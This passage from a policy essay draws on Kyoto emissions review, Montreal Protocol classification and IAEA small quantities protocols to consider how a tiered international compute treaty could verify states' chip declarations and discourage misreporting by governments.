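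| Repeated adjustment | Reviewers adjusted the same key source, worth 2% or more of emissions, three years running |

The fourth test caught states whose totals were wrong by a modest amount every year. If reviewers raised a state's total from 100 to 105 million tonnes each year, the state would never fail the 7% test. Its percentages would add up to 20 after four years, the most the fourth test allowed, and it would fail in the fifth year, when they reached 25. The last test had an exception for states that had asked for help before 2008 and were receiving it. A UNFCCC draft for 2013 to 2020 kept the 7% figure for missing sources.

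All these tests measured the quality of a state's inventory, regardless of how much the state emitted.

A state that failed a test kept its right to trade unless the enforcement branch of the Compliance Committee met and decided to suspend that right. The reviewers first had to record a "question of implementation", the formal name for a breach of a binding rule that the state had not corrected in the time allowed. The question then went to the committee, where a facilitative branch advised states and the enforcement branch ruled on breaches. The numerical tests reduced the enforcement branch's discretion.

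A state automatically became eligible to trade emissions units 16 months after it submitted its first report on its limit and its accounts, unless the enforcement branch found against it. It could start earlier if the branch had already decided not to pursue the questions raised in its review. After that it stayed eligible until the branch ruled otherwise. A slow review therefore worked in the state's favour. The same default in a compute treaty would keep a state in the lower tier while reviewers argued about its chips, so the treaty would probably need the opposite default.

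One Kyoto rule turned a reviewed figure into a new duty without a vote. To stop states from selling allowances that they would need themselves, the rule made each state keep a reserve of 90% of its five-year limit or five times its most recently reviewed annual emissions, whichever was lower. For example, a state with a limit of 500 million tonnes and reviewed emissions of 80 million had to keep 400 million in reserve and could sell 100 million. If the next reviewed inventory showed 84 million, the reserve rose to 420 million. A state that had already sold 100 million then received a notice from the secretariat and had 30 days to bring its holdings back up. This is close to automatic reclassification, based on a figure that experts had checked rather than on the state's first declaration.

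### Greece and Canada in 2008

Greece was the first state to lose its right to trade emissions, because of how it managed its inventory rather than the figures in it. In the first half of 2007 the technical work moved from an outside contractor to the environment ministry, and by early 2008 part of it had moved to another contractor. Reviewers visited during these changes. According to UNFCCC (2008), they could not tell who was responsible for what or how the first contractor had passed on its knowledge, and they had no chance to meet the new staff. Greece did not submit the inventory due in April 2007 until 23 November.

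The reviewers recorded a question of implementation, which reached the secretariat on 28 December 2007. The enforcement branch voted unanimously in January to take up the case. It consulted four outside experts, two of whom had been on the review team, and held a hearing in early March at Greece's request. Greece described its new arrangements, and the branch acknowledged the progress. The branch still found Greece in breach on 6 March, because it was still unclear whether the system would keep working after another change of contractor.

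The branch made its final decision on 17 April, by eight votes to one. By then Greece had submitted its next inventory on time, but the branch held that this alone did not prove that the system worked. The decision barred Greece from trading and gave it three months to produce a plan. Greece sent one in July, but in October the branch judged it insufficient and asked for another.

A new visit to Greece settled the matter. The team examined an inventory that the new system had produced and talked to the staff. UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) records that the reviewers found the system fully working. The ministry had arranged for its own staff to stay involved throughout the contractor's five-year term, named deputies to cover for people who left, and set up procedures to archive the data in-house. The branch restored Greece's rights on 13 November, almost seven months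 after taking them away.

Canada's case was shorter. Reviewers found that its registry did not meet the requirements on the date of their report, and the Compliance Committee received the question in mid-April 2008. The branch decided on 2 May to proceed, and Canada asked for a hearing and sent a written submission. On 15 June the branch dropped the case, apparently because Canada's registry was working by then. A government can install missing software within weeks, but Greece had to show that an office could do its job over time, which required an inventory and a visit.

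In 2011 the branch also barred Romania and Ukraine from trading because of weaknesses in how they prepared their inventories. Both regained the right in 2012.

State M, with three officials and one foreign-owned campus, could easily end up in Greece's position. Its declaration might be correct in a given year only because one competent person wrote it. The Greek case suggests that reviewers can detect this weakness and that a government can fix it in under a year if the penalty matters to it. But Greece's penalty was the loss of a benefit. If a compute treaty put a state in the upper tier because its office was weak, that same office would have to carry out the heavier duties.

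### What 4,000 working days a year achieved

Pulles tried to measure whether expert review had improved the inventory figures. He sent a questionnaire to about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff, and 46 replied. From their answers he estimated that an in-country review took roughly 150 working days and a centralised one 83, counting everyone involved. He put the total for some 40 states at about 4,000 working days a year, or about 18 full-time jobs, with the secretariat doing a quarter of the work.

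Pulles then compared each state's successive estimates of its 2008 emissions. If reviewers had been finding serious errors, the later estimates should have moved away from the earlier ones. Apart from land use, most changes between consecutive submissions were below 3%, with about as many increases as decreases. The uncertainty of a national total is generally between 3% and 8%. Pulles concludes that nobody can show that the later figures are closer to the truth, and he likens the process to "using a sledgehammer to crack a nut".

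He compared inventories only with other inventories, so his results would not show an error that a state repeated every year. The reviews had also been running since the early 2000s, so the worst mistakes may have been corrected before 2010, when the submissions he compared for this test begin. The workload estimate relies on the memories of a fairly small group. Still, if reviewers had regularly caught large omissions, the totals would have changed noticeably, and he found no such change.

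Land use, which covers forests and soils, was the exception. Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported land use in the same year as a source of emissions in some submissions and as a net absorber in others. Reviewers accepted both versions. Pulles blames the IPCC's guidance, which he thinks is either underdeveloped or open to different readings, and he suggests leaving the sector out of reporting if the science is too uncertain. The Kyoto rules had already prevented the quality of land-use figures from affecting a state's right to trade, although a state could not issue credits for a forestry activity if adjustments to it were too large. A sensible equivalent for a compute treaty would be to collect the least reliable figures, such as the compute used for synthetic data, but leave them out of the tier calculation.

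Pulles discusses a state close to its limit, which is the case most relevant to tiers. Uncertainty in a national total did not affect compliance, since a state had either met its limit or not. Suppose the limit is 100 million tonnes and the state reports 99 million, with a 95% chance that the true figure is within 5 million of that. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in three chance that the state is over its limit. A small, defensible change of method could move the estimate from 99 to 101 million and turn a pass into a failure. Pulles argues that no team of experts could settle such a case on technical grounds, but adds that none had arisen so far.

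This problem would arise more often with compute thresholds, because the largest buyers are adding chips quickly and each would have to cross the line. It is smaller for chips than for emissions, since inspectors can count chips exactly, but greater for training runs, where the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, a much wider margin than the one on most national emission totals. Reviewers could tell a state that its method was wrong, but not which side of 5 × 10^25 FLOP it was really on. The parties would have to agree in advance that the reviewed figure counts, as Kyoto's members did.

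Pulles supports keeping review because he thinks it gives governments confidence in one another's figures, makes inventories more transparent and deters cheating. His data cannot show whether it deters cheating, because revisions would be small whether governments feared the reviewers or had never wanted to cheat. The second explanation is quite plausible for this period. Developed countries' reported emissions for 2008 to 2012 were 11% to 17% below the 1990 level, largely because of economic change in the former Soviet Union and central Europe, while the protocol's overall aim was only a 5% cut. Many governments therefore had no need to understate their emissions. A state with 99,000 H100-equivalents and a military data centre would have a much stronger motive to under-report.

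To save effort, Pulles proposes that reviewers ignore any problem that would change a national total by less than a half or a third of that total's uncertainty, provided that the state names its data sources, automatic checks find nothing serious and the emission factors look normal. If the uncertainty were 5 million tonnes, a team would ignore anything below about 2 million. He concedes that small problems could still matter for a state near its limit. Reviewers under a tiered treaty could apply the same idea by first sorting states by their distance from the threshold. A declaration of 2,000 chips needs little more than an automatic check, so reviewers could spend most of the 83 or 150 days on the few states where a small error would change the tier.

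### What the Paris Agreement gave up

The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended regular reporting and review to about 190 countries. Pulles calculated that even a review every two years would double the work of the experts and the secretariat. The parties to the agreement also chose a gentler form of review. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding limits only for developed countries, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

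Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own target and reports every two years on its emissions and progress. The agreement requires the review to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Experts still compare inventories with the IPCC's methods, question the government and publish a report. They can recommend corrections, but they no longer calculate adjustments, so the state's own figure stands even if they think it is wrong. They also cannot judge whether a target is adequate, or whether a developing country needs the flexibility it claims.

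There is still a committee, but it has no enforcement branch. It can take up a case on its own initiative if a state fails to submit a required report. If a state's reports are persistently and significantly inconsistent with the rules, the committee needs that state's consent to look into them. It can offer advice or help draw up a plan, but it cannot impose penalties.

The Paris rules are reasonable when a state's duties do not depend on the reviewed figure, and they brought in countries that would never have accepted Kyoto's terms. They would work badly for automatic tiers. If State X declared 98,000 H100-equivalents and the reviewers were confident that the figure should be 104,000, they could publish their opinion, but X would stay in the lower tier. If such rules had applied to Greece in 2008, reviewers would have recommended a better handover between contractors, but no enforcement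 branch could have barred Greece from emissions trading until it arranged one.

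## Treaties in which a state's own figures set its category

Under the Paris Agreement, a doubtful figure can go uncorrected because no duty depends on it. In two older systems, a state's duties do depend on the figures it reports. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries later deadlines if they consume little enough of the substances it controls. Nuclear safeguards exempt states with very little nuclear material from most of the usual reporting and inspection. Each system has only two categories, but these systems are the closest precedents for tiers based on declarations.

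### A limit of 0.3 kilograms per head

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol sets two conditions for the later deadlines. The state must be a developing country, and each year it must consume less than 0.3 kilograms per head of the first group of controlled substances, which are five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons. States that qualified could phase out these chemicals ten years later than others. They could also draw on the treaty's Multilateral Fund for developing countries, while states that failed the test had to contribute to it. The formula is:

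consumption per head = (production + imports − exports) ÷ population

The treaty weights each substance by the damage it does, so a kilogram of CFC-12 counts as one and a kilogram of halon-1301 as ten. The limit for a country of 10 million people is 3,000 weighted tonnes. If it consumes 2,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 90 tonnes of halon-1301, its total is 2,900 and it qualifies. Another 20 tonnes of halon-1301 would raise the total to 3,100, which is over the limit. The weights, which the treaty lists, serve the same purpose as the conversion to H100-equivalents.

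Population affects the result as much as tonnage, since a government that overstates its population by a tenth raises its limit by a tenth. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the Ozone Secretariat normally used UN population estimates. When Lebanon's figure differed significantly from the UN's, the treaty's Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that deals with compliance, advised that Lebanon's should prevail.

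Only half of the test is arithmetic, because the state must also count as a developing country. The parties adopted a list of developing countries in 1989, and in 1992 they declined to set criteria for adding to it. Under *Decision IV/7*, they consider each application individually. Georgia, Moldova, South Africa, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan all applied later, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification*.

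The Secretariat did the calculations from the data countries reported. When a country had reported none, the Secretariat made its own estimate, and a group of experts looked at some countries near the limit. The Secretariat and any party had the right to formally question a reported figure, but nobody did in the period Victor studied, which ended in December 1995. The Secretariat wrote to governments whose numbers looked unreasonable, but its yearly reports dealt only with missing data. The Implementation Committee was more demanding with states outside the treaty that wanted an exemption from its trade restrictions, and accepted 13 of the 22 whose data it considered.

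### Six states above the limit

In 1993 the parties noted in *Decision V/4* that Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did not have Article 5 status because each consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per head. In the same decision they reclassified Malta and Bahrain as Article 5 countries, with effect from 1991, because their data showed consumption below the limit. Malta had roughly 370,000 people, so its limit was about 110 tonnes a year, and a few shipping containers of refrigerant could have determined its category.

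The parties promised to revise the status of the six if further data justified it. All of them except Cyprus are Article 5 states today. Cyprus asked in 2005 to leave the list of developing countries altogether, as Slovenia and Malta had done earlier and Romania and Croatia did later. These five states, all now members of the European Union, gave up the classification by choice, without their consumption figures requiring it.

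*Decision VI/5*, from 1994, set the terms for a developing country that failed the test at first and passed it later. The country did not have to pay into the Multilateral Fund, and it could use whatever remained of the ten-year delay. But the parties urged it not to ask the fund for money for its national programme, unless it had originally been misclassified because of incomplete data. A compute treaty could likewise relax some of a state's duties before others, for instance by keeping the state under inspection for some years after its declared total fell below the threshold.

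The parties were much less strict with a state that already had the status and then rose above the limit, which did not automatically end the status. *Decision IV/15* provides for them to consider such a case individually when the country asks. The Implementation Committee would then look for an "amicable solution", which might include a schedule for cutting consumption, or technical and financial help. If a compute treaty copied this rule, State X would not automatically lose its category by passing 100,000 H100-equivalents, but would be invited to discuss its case. Rising above the limit would be the usual case for compute, because holdings are growing.

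### States that had sent no figure

An automatic rule must also cover states that send no figures. According to Victor, 51 developing countries and nine other parties were overdue with their base-year figures by 1994. Under Decision VI/5, the Secretariat could temporarily classify a developing country with overdue figures, using whatever information it had. This status lasted two years and could be extended by up to two more if the country had asked for help with its data. A country would also lose the status if it still had no base-year figures a year after the Multilateral Fund had approved its national programme and support for an ozone office.

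After Mauritania repeatedly failed to report, the Implementation Committee recommended withdrawing the country's Article 5 status, and the missing data arrived within days. Victor calls the effect of the threat evident in this one case, but notes that it covered only base-year figures and that yearly figures remained late and incomplete. The treaty also allowed estimates, so a government could quickly submit a figure without having counted anything.

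By 2003 the parties had become more patient. In *Decision XV/17* they confirmed that Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had reported and no longer needed a temporary classification. Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Principe and Somalia had sent nothing, although all four had received help with data collection. The parties found these four in breach of their reporting duties, urged them to report and asked the Implementation Committee to review them again, but did not take away their status. Cape Verde was still on the March 2014 list of Article 5 states reproduced by FindLaw (2025).

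Leniency did little harm here because none of the four was likely to be a large consumer, but it would be a poor default for a state with several big data centres. The Secretariat's power to classify on "the information available" is the more useful part of the ozone rule. A compute treaty could give its own secretariat the same power, and exporters' records would usually be enough to distinguish a state with a few hundred chips from one with 150,000.

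### Five breaches that disappeared

The treaty now also caps each state's yearly consumption of HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. These caps do not affect a state's category, but they show what happens when a declared figure exceeds a limit. Nearly all parties have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

In August 2026 the Ozone Secretariat listed eight possible breaches of the 2024 limits that the parties had not yet considered. Five were no longer possible breaches because the state concerned had corrected its data. Four of those five concerned HFCs, which the treaty measures in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

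| State | Limit | First figure | Corrected figure | Distance below limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 169,249 | 169,266 | 169,245 | 0.002% |
| Mozambique | 655,255 | 1,184,182 | 652,110 | 0.5% |
| Uganda | 39,432 | 94,318 | 35,728 | 9% |
| Namibia | 774,924 | 916,622 | 600,368 | 23% |

The fifth state, Sri Lanka, had reported 34 weighted tonnes of methyl bromide, a pesticide, against a limit of zero. It later confirmed that the chemical was for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment, which the limit does not cover.

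Eritrea's correction of 21 tonnes of CO2 equivalent corresponds to about 15 kilograms of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant. That is roughly one cylinder, which somebody may have counted twice. Mozambique's correction looks more convenient, because it removed 45% of the country's total and left it half a per cent below its limit, but large errors can be honest too. Customs officers might enter a blend under the wrong code, record what an import licence allowed instead of what arrived, or include the gas already inside imported air conditioners, which the treaty leaves out. The Secretariat's table gives only the totals before and after, so it can't show which corrections were honest.

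This is harder to judge because the table lists only figures above a limit. A state whose mistake left it safely below the limit would not appear there and would have less reason to recheck its figures. Even honest corrections would therefore tend to come from states that benefit from them.

Other states reported figures that put them in breach and let those figures stand. Cabo Verde (Cape Verde) reported 108,546 tonnes against a limit of 38,791, and Mali's figure for 2025 was almost four times its limit. The Ozone Secretariat was still waiting for both to explain. Israel reported itself to the Implementation Committee in 2025 for exceeding a limit on an older family of refrigerants, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record of the committee's recommendations. The mild penalties probably make states more willing to report such figures.

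All five corrections relied on a paragraph of Decision VI/5, the 1994 decision on Article 5 status. For a state's category, that paragraph allows corrections with an explanatory note but rules out any change of classification for that year. For the yearly caps, the corrected figure clears the state for the same year. A compute treaty would have to choose between these two rules. Suppose a state declares 104,000 H100-equivalents and corrects this to 99,000 a few months later. Under the classification rule, it would stay in the upper tier for that year, which removes much of the gain from a convenient correction. But the same would happen to a state that had double-counted 5,000 rented chips.

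The parties ask for more evidence when a correction would change the limit itself. An HFC limit comes from the state's own past consumption, so a higher figure for those years permits more consumption in every later one. Guinea's case shows the calculation. In 2025 it obtained approval for revised figures of 1,896,234, 1,728,541 and 1,715,084 tonnes for 2020 to 2022, and for the older refrigerants it had used in 2009 and 2010. For most developing countries the limit is the average of the three HFC years plus 65% of the average for the older refrigerants:

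1,779,953 + 0.65 × 29,232 ≈ 1,798,954 tonnes

Guinea reported consumption of 1,836,016 tonnes for 2024, about 2% above a limit calculated entirely from its own figures. Morocco, Brazil, Kiribati and several others also had revisions approved. The Ozone Secretariat's record shows that the Implementation Committee turned down Armenia and Somalia in 2025 because they had not supplied enough evidence, and invited them to try again.

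### States with very little nuclear material

Most states without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state with very little nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures to spare the state work that would serve little purpose. More than 100 states have concluded one, according to an IAEA guide.

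The main limits are one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. Enriched uranium counts according to how useful it would be for a bomb. At 20% enrichment or more, its weight is multiplied by the enrichment, so two kilograms enriched to 50% count as one. Below 20%, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment, so a state would need 80 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5% to reach the one-kilogram limit. H100-equivalents measure only speed, but a compute treaty could similarly give less weight to chips poorly suited to training.

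The suspension ends without a vote. Under the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), it lasts only "until such time as" the state exceeds the limits or decides to build a nuclear facility. The state must notify the agency well before it exceeds the limits, and as soon as it has decided to build a facility. From then on the full agreement applies. The reclassification is almost purely automatic, and the state's own notice signals the change.

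The original small quantities protocol, from 1974, let states hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them, as the IAEA acknowledged in 2005, and suspended the agency's right to inspect. The agency therefore had no initial figure for a state's holdings and could not tell whether the state was approaching the limit. A state that planned a reactor had to give only six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material, according to Arms Control Today, and the agency could not demand early design information.

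The IAEA's Board of Governors changed the standard text of the small quantities protocol in September 2005. States with a protocol now have to submit an initial report on all their nuclear material, provide design information as soon as they decide to build a facility, and accept inspections. States that already have a facility, or plan one, can no longer use the protocol. States in this lower category therefore have to report enough for the agency to judge whether they belong there. A compute treaty needs the same minimum reporting from states in its lower tier. If states below 100,000 H100-equivalents declared nothing, the treaty body would learn that a state had crossed the threshold only if that state reported it.

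The Board could change the model text, but each of the 76 protocols already in force was an agreement with a particular state and could be changed only with that state's consent. Some governments have taken two decades to agree. According to the IAEA, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Zambia switched to the new version between July 2024 and June 2025. In its report on 2024, the IAEA could draw conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all still had the old text. The EU (2026) complained in June that some states had yet to update.

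The compute threshold will need revising as algorithms improve. If each state has to agree separately to a new figure, states just above it will have a strong incentive to delay. The Montreal Protocol offers a better model because a qualified majority of its parties can tighten the schedules for substances already controlled, and the change binds all parties.

### How Saudi Arabia changed category

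Saudi Arabia, one of the six states above the ozone limit in 1993, had a small quantities protocol, which applies lighter nuclear safeguards, while planning a nuclear power programme. The lighter rules still applied in September 2024 because its first reactor had not started, according to USAGM, the US government's broadcasting agency. Its intentions caused some concern because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said that the country would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did.

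Saudi Arabia moved to full safeguards at its own request, not under the automatic rule. The IAEA had discussed the move with Riyadh for years, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, had urged the dozens of states with such protocols to amend or give them up, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. In July 2024 Saudi Arabia asked to end its protocol, and an exchange of letters brought the change into force on 31 December, as IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2024) records.

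If the revised text had applied to Saudi Arabia, the decision to build the reactor would have ended the lighter rules, probably years earlier. Under the old text, the agency had to persuade the kingdom to give them up. It succeeded, but the kingdom had a say over the timing, which an automatic rule is meant to prevent.

### Why compute is a harder case

Few states come near the nuclear limits by accident. Most of those with a small quantities protocol have no reactor and no plan for one. In 2005 an IAEA official told Arms Control Today that only a few had a planned or existing facility. A hospital's or university's small stock is far below the fuel needed for a power station, so an error of 10% would almost never change a state's category. Compute has no such gap, because a state can hold any number of chips. A state adding 4,000 H100-equivalents a month may be within 10% of a threshold of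 100,000 for five months.

The Montreal Protocol's test divided consumption by population because its purpose was fairness between rich and poor countries. Dividing compute by population would put the wrong states in the upper tier of a compute treaty. If State M has 5 million people and 110,000 H100-equivalents, it has 22 for every thousand people. A country of 300 million with a million H100-equivalents has 3.3. The second country can train far larger models, so total compute is the better measure, even though a middle-income host may find it unfair.

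Both older systems can also draw on physical evidence. Gases mix into the air, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes concern about a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23 and estimates from atmospheric monitoring. Scientists had earlier detected unreported emissions of CFC-11 in the same way. Such measurements can show that some reported figures are wrong, but they don't give a country's consumption per head, so they could not have determined its Article 5 status. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and sample material, and traces of it persist in dust. No instrument can detect from a distance that a state owns more chips than it declared, although electricity use and sales records are partial substitutes.

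The revised nuclear trigger would transfer best to a compute treaty. If the treaty moved State M to a higher tier when it approved the extension to its campus, the government would have the whole construction period to hire staff and arrange access for inspectors. The approval is also public, so neighbours and journalists can notice it. But a data centre's computing capacity can grow without new buildings. If the company replaced State M's 60,000 H100-equivalents with chips twice as fast, the total would reach 120,000. The trigger would therefore have to cover large chip orders as well as construction permits.

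## Why states and companies misreport

A trigger tied to building permits or chip orders works only if the government passes the information on, and sometimes it would gain by keeping it back. A small model shows when. Let b be what a state gains by staying in the lower tier, meaning the inspections, notices and staff costs that it avoids. If the state under-reports, the treaty body catches it with probability p. The state then loses the gain and pays a penalty S, such as a fine or the loss of its vote. If an honest declaration counts as zero, under-reporting brings on average:

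(1 − p) × b − p × S

Concealment pays when this is above zero, which means when:

p < b ÷ (b + S)

If a state gains b = 10 from undetected under-reporting and loses S = 30, in the same unit, when the treaty body catches it, under-reporting benefits the state on average only if it expects the chance of being caught to be below 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. At an expected chance of 20%, it gains 8 − 6 = 2 on average, while at 30% it loses 2.

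Better detection and heavier penalties can partly substitute for each other. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty S must be at least 90 to deter the state, but if the chance is 50%, a penalty of 10 is enough. Treaty penalties are seldom heavy and often come late. Syria, for example, kept its vote for more than seven years after its false declaration.

Nobody has measured b, p or S for a compute treaty, and a government has to guess p. The model also treats the government as a single calculating decision-maker, when many officials report honestly whatever the odds. The model is still useful for comparing rules because it shows which ones make cheating more tempting.

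### The gain near the threshold

Most states are too far from the threshold to gain anything by understating their holdings slightly. But State X, with 104,000 H100-equivalents, could get under it by leaving out just over 4,000, or about 500 servers. That omission would earn it the full 10, and inspectors would be less likely to notice it than a larger one.

Automatic reclassification raises b for a state in X's position because it makes the heavier duties certain. Suppose instead that a conference votes on each change of tier, and X expects its allies to block the change four times in ten. X then loses only 6 on average by declaring the chips, so it gains only 6 by hiding them, and the dividing line falls to 6 ÷ 36, or 17%.

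Smaller steps would reduce the temptation to misreport. If the treaty added the duties in five steps worth 2 each, a state just above one step would gain only 2 by slightly understating its figure, and the line would be 2 ÷ 32, or about 6%. To save the full 10, the state would have to hide enough chips to fall below all five steps.

Letting states correct their declarations without penalty can encourage honesty. Suppose a new government in State X finds that its predecessor left out 7,000 H100-equivalents, and thinks the treaty body has a 50% chance of finding out. If the treaty punishes every correction, the government loses 30 units for certain by correcting the declaration and 10 on average by staying silent, so it will probably say nothing. If the only consequence of a correction is a move to the upper tier, correcting is the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is above 25%.

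The same leniency encourages under-reporting if it lasts too long. A state that can correct its figure without penalty even after reviewers question it never incurs the penalty S, so it gains by under-reporting unless discovery is certain. Ending the penalty-free period at the first question helps, but not if the state hears about investigations in advance. If X is warned half the time and corrects its declaration before the inspectors arrive, the chance of discovery needed to deter under-reporting rises from 25% to 40%. Outsiders may not be able to tell such a correction from an honest one, as with the corrections that removed five possible breaches of the Montreal Protocol in 2026.

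### Income figures near an aid threshold

The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA), which gives poor countries grants and cheap loans, has a real threshold that can be used to test the model. A country is generally eligible if its gross national income (GNI) per head is below a yearly limit. This rule is softer than an automatic tier. According to *The double-edged effects of IDA aid on conflict and governance* (2025), a brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, countries leave the programme after three consecutive years above the limit, and small or vulnerable states can get exemptions.

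*The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) found that aid as a share of national income drops by about 59% on average after a country crosses the limit, because other donors tend to cut their aid too. A country that received aid worth 10% of its income would end up with about 4%.

Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs that governments understate their income figures to avoid this. If they do, more countries than expected should report incomes slightly below the IDA limit. The paper checked for this pattern in both the lightly revised figures from back issues of the printed *World Bank Atlas* and the heavily revised figures that the World Bank now offers for download.

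The older figures showed patterns consistent with shading, but only among countries that depended on aid. This fits the model, since those countries had the most to lose. The result held under different statistical methods but was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries. The pattern was gone in the revised data, so later corrections apparently removed most or all of the bias.

*Aid, Eligibility Rules and Manipulation of Reported Income Levels* also finds that aid falls sharply above the income limit, but its preliminary tests showed no significant cluster of countries just below the limit, and it concludes that under-reporting is probably rare. The two results are compatible if only a few aid-dependent governments understate their income, because a test on all countries could easily miss them.

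The evidence therefore suggests only that some governments probably shade a figure when a lot of money depends on it. Even slight shading would matter for tiers, because the first figure determines the state's duties for the year. If an accurate revision comes two years later, the state has already avoided two years of inspections.

Researchers could not repeat the income test on compute declarations. The test needs many countries near the limit over many years, and a compute treaty might have only two or three states near its threshold at any time, too few for a cluster to be evidence of misreporting. However, national income is an estimate that involves many defensible choices. States would have less room to shade their chip figures once the treaty has fixed the number format and the counting rules.

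### When a higher figure is worth more

Governments sometimes prefer to overstate. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* summarises a study by the economist Luis Martinez, who compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. This light increases with economic activity, and governments can't easily fake it. Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and classified their political systems using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy.

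For the same increase in night-time light, autocracies reported higher growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. An earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification could not explain the gap. The gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid.

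The finding about aid fits well with that of Kerner and colleagues. A government that wants to keep its aid has a reason not to look richer, and it loses that reason once the aid ends. But the estimate is an average, so it cannot show that any particular country's figure is false. It also depends on how growth translates into light, which varies between countries. Estimates that allow for this variation are more cautious.

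A compute treaty could create the same incentive if the upper tier brought status, votes or easier access to chips. Suppose these benefits are worth 6 to State X and the duties cost 10. X then gains only 4 on net from hiding chips, and the dividing line falls to 4 ÷ 34, or 12%. If the benefits are worth 14, X would rather be in the upper tier. With 94,000 H100-equivalents, it might claim 101,000 by counting broken chips or chips it has ordered but not received.

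If the benefits of each tier exactly offset its duties, states would have no incentive to over-report or under-report, but no single package would achieve that balance for every state. State M might welcome inspectors in exchange for reliable chip imports, while a nuclear power with its own chip industry would want neither. It would be simpler not to tie votes and chip access to the tiers. The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps council seats separate from compute figures.

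Over-reporting is easier to check than under-reporting. Inspectors who doubt a claim of 101,000 chips can ask to see them, but they can't ask to see chips that the state denies having. A false claim could still do harm before anyone checked it, because a rival might believe it and buy more chips.

### Secret sites

Secrecy is a reason to under-report that doesn't depend on the threshold. Military planners may not want anyone to know how much compute they have or where it is, even if declaring it would leave the state in the same tier. If declaring a secret site costs the state an additional amount e, under-reporting pays when:

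p < (b + e) ÷ (b + e + S)

With b = 10, e = 10 and S = 30, the dividing line rises from 25% to 40%. For a state far from the threshold, where b = 0, the line is still 25%. Secrecy can therefore lead to false declarations where a reviewer thinking only about tiers would not look for them.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) discusses an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to judge whether an adversary is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Daley adds that a state that expected a lead in AI to be decisive would have no reason to give warning of its runs. The states with the most compute may therefore have the strongest incentive to hide their runs.

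Governments have avoided this problem before by leaving the category that was hard to verify out of the treaty. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

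Exempting military compute would damage a tiered treaty because states could lower their declared totals by moving compute to the military. State X could transfer 5,000 of its 104,000 H100-equivalents to the defence ministry and drop to 99,000 without hiding anything. A better compromise would let a state declare one total for all its military sites without giving their locations. That total would count towards the state's tier, but rivals would still learn the size of the military's holdings and inspectors would have no site to visit.

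Some governments would also fear that a list of declared sites could be used as a list of targets. This is a weak reason to leave out the largest sites. Daley notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and 100,000 H100s need 70 megawatts for the chips alone. But an enemy could use a list that included owners, users and chip types to choose which buildings to hit first. A military site with 7,000 H100s needs only about 5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary part of a large base, so its location may be secret. The treaty body could keep site lists confidential, but a state that expected a war might not trust it to.

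### Hidden by the government or hidden from it

A government may also sign a false declaration unknowingly, because its companies have deceived it or someone has made an honest mistake. The case of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas used to expand insulating foam, shows how hard it can be to tell a government that is hiding the truth from one that doesn't know it.

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. Its concentration in the air fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that. They thought faster leakage from old foam was an improbable explanation, because the leakage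 rate would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from South Korea and Japan to narrow down where the rise in emissions came from. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase made up 40% to 60% of the global rise and came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. The researchers could not locate the sources more precisely, and air samples cannot show what officials knew.

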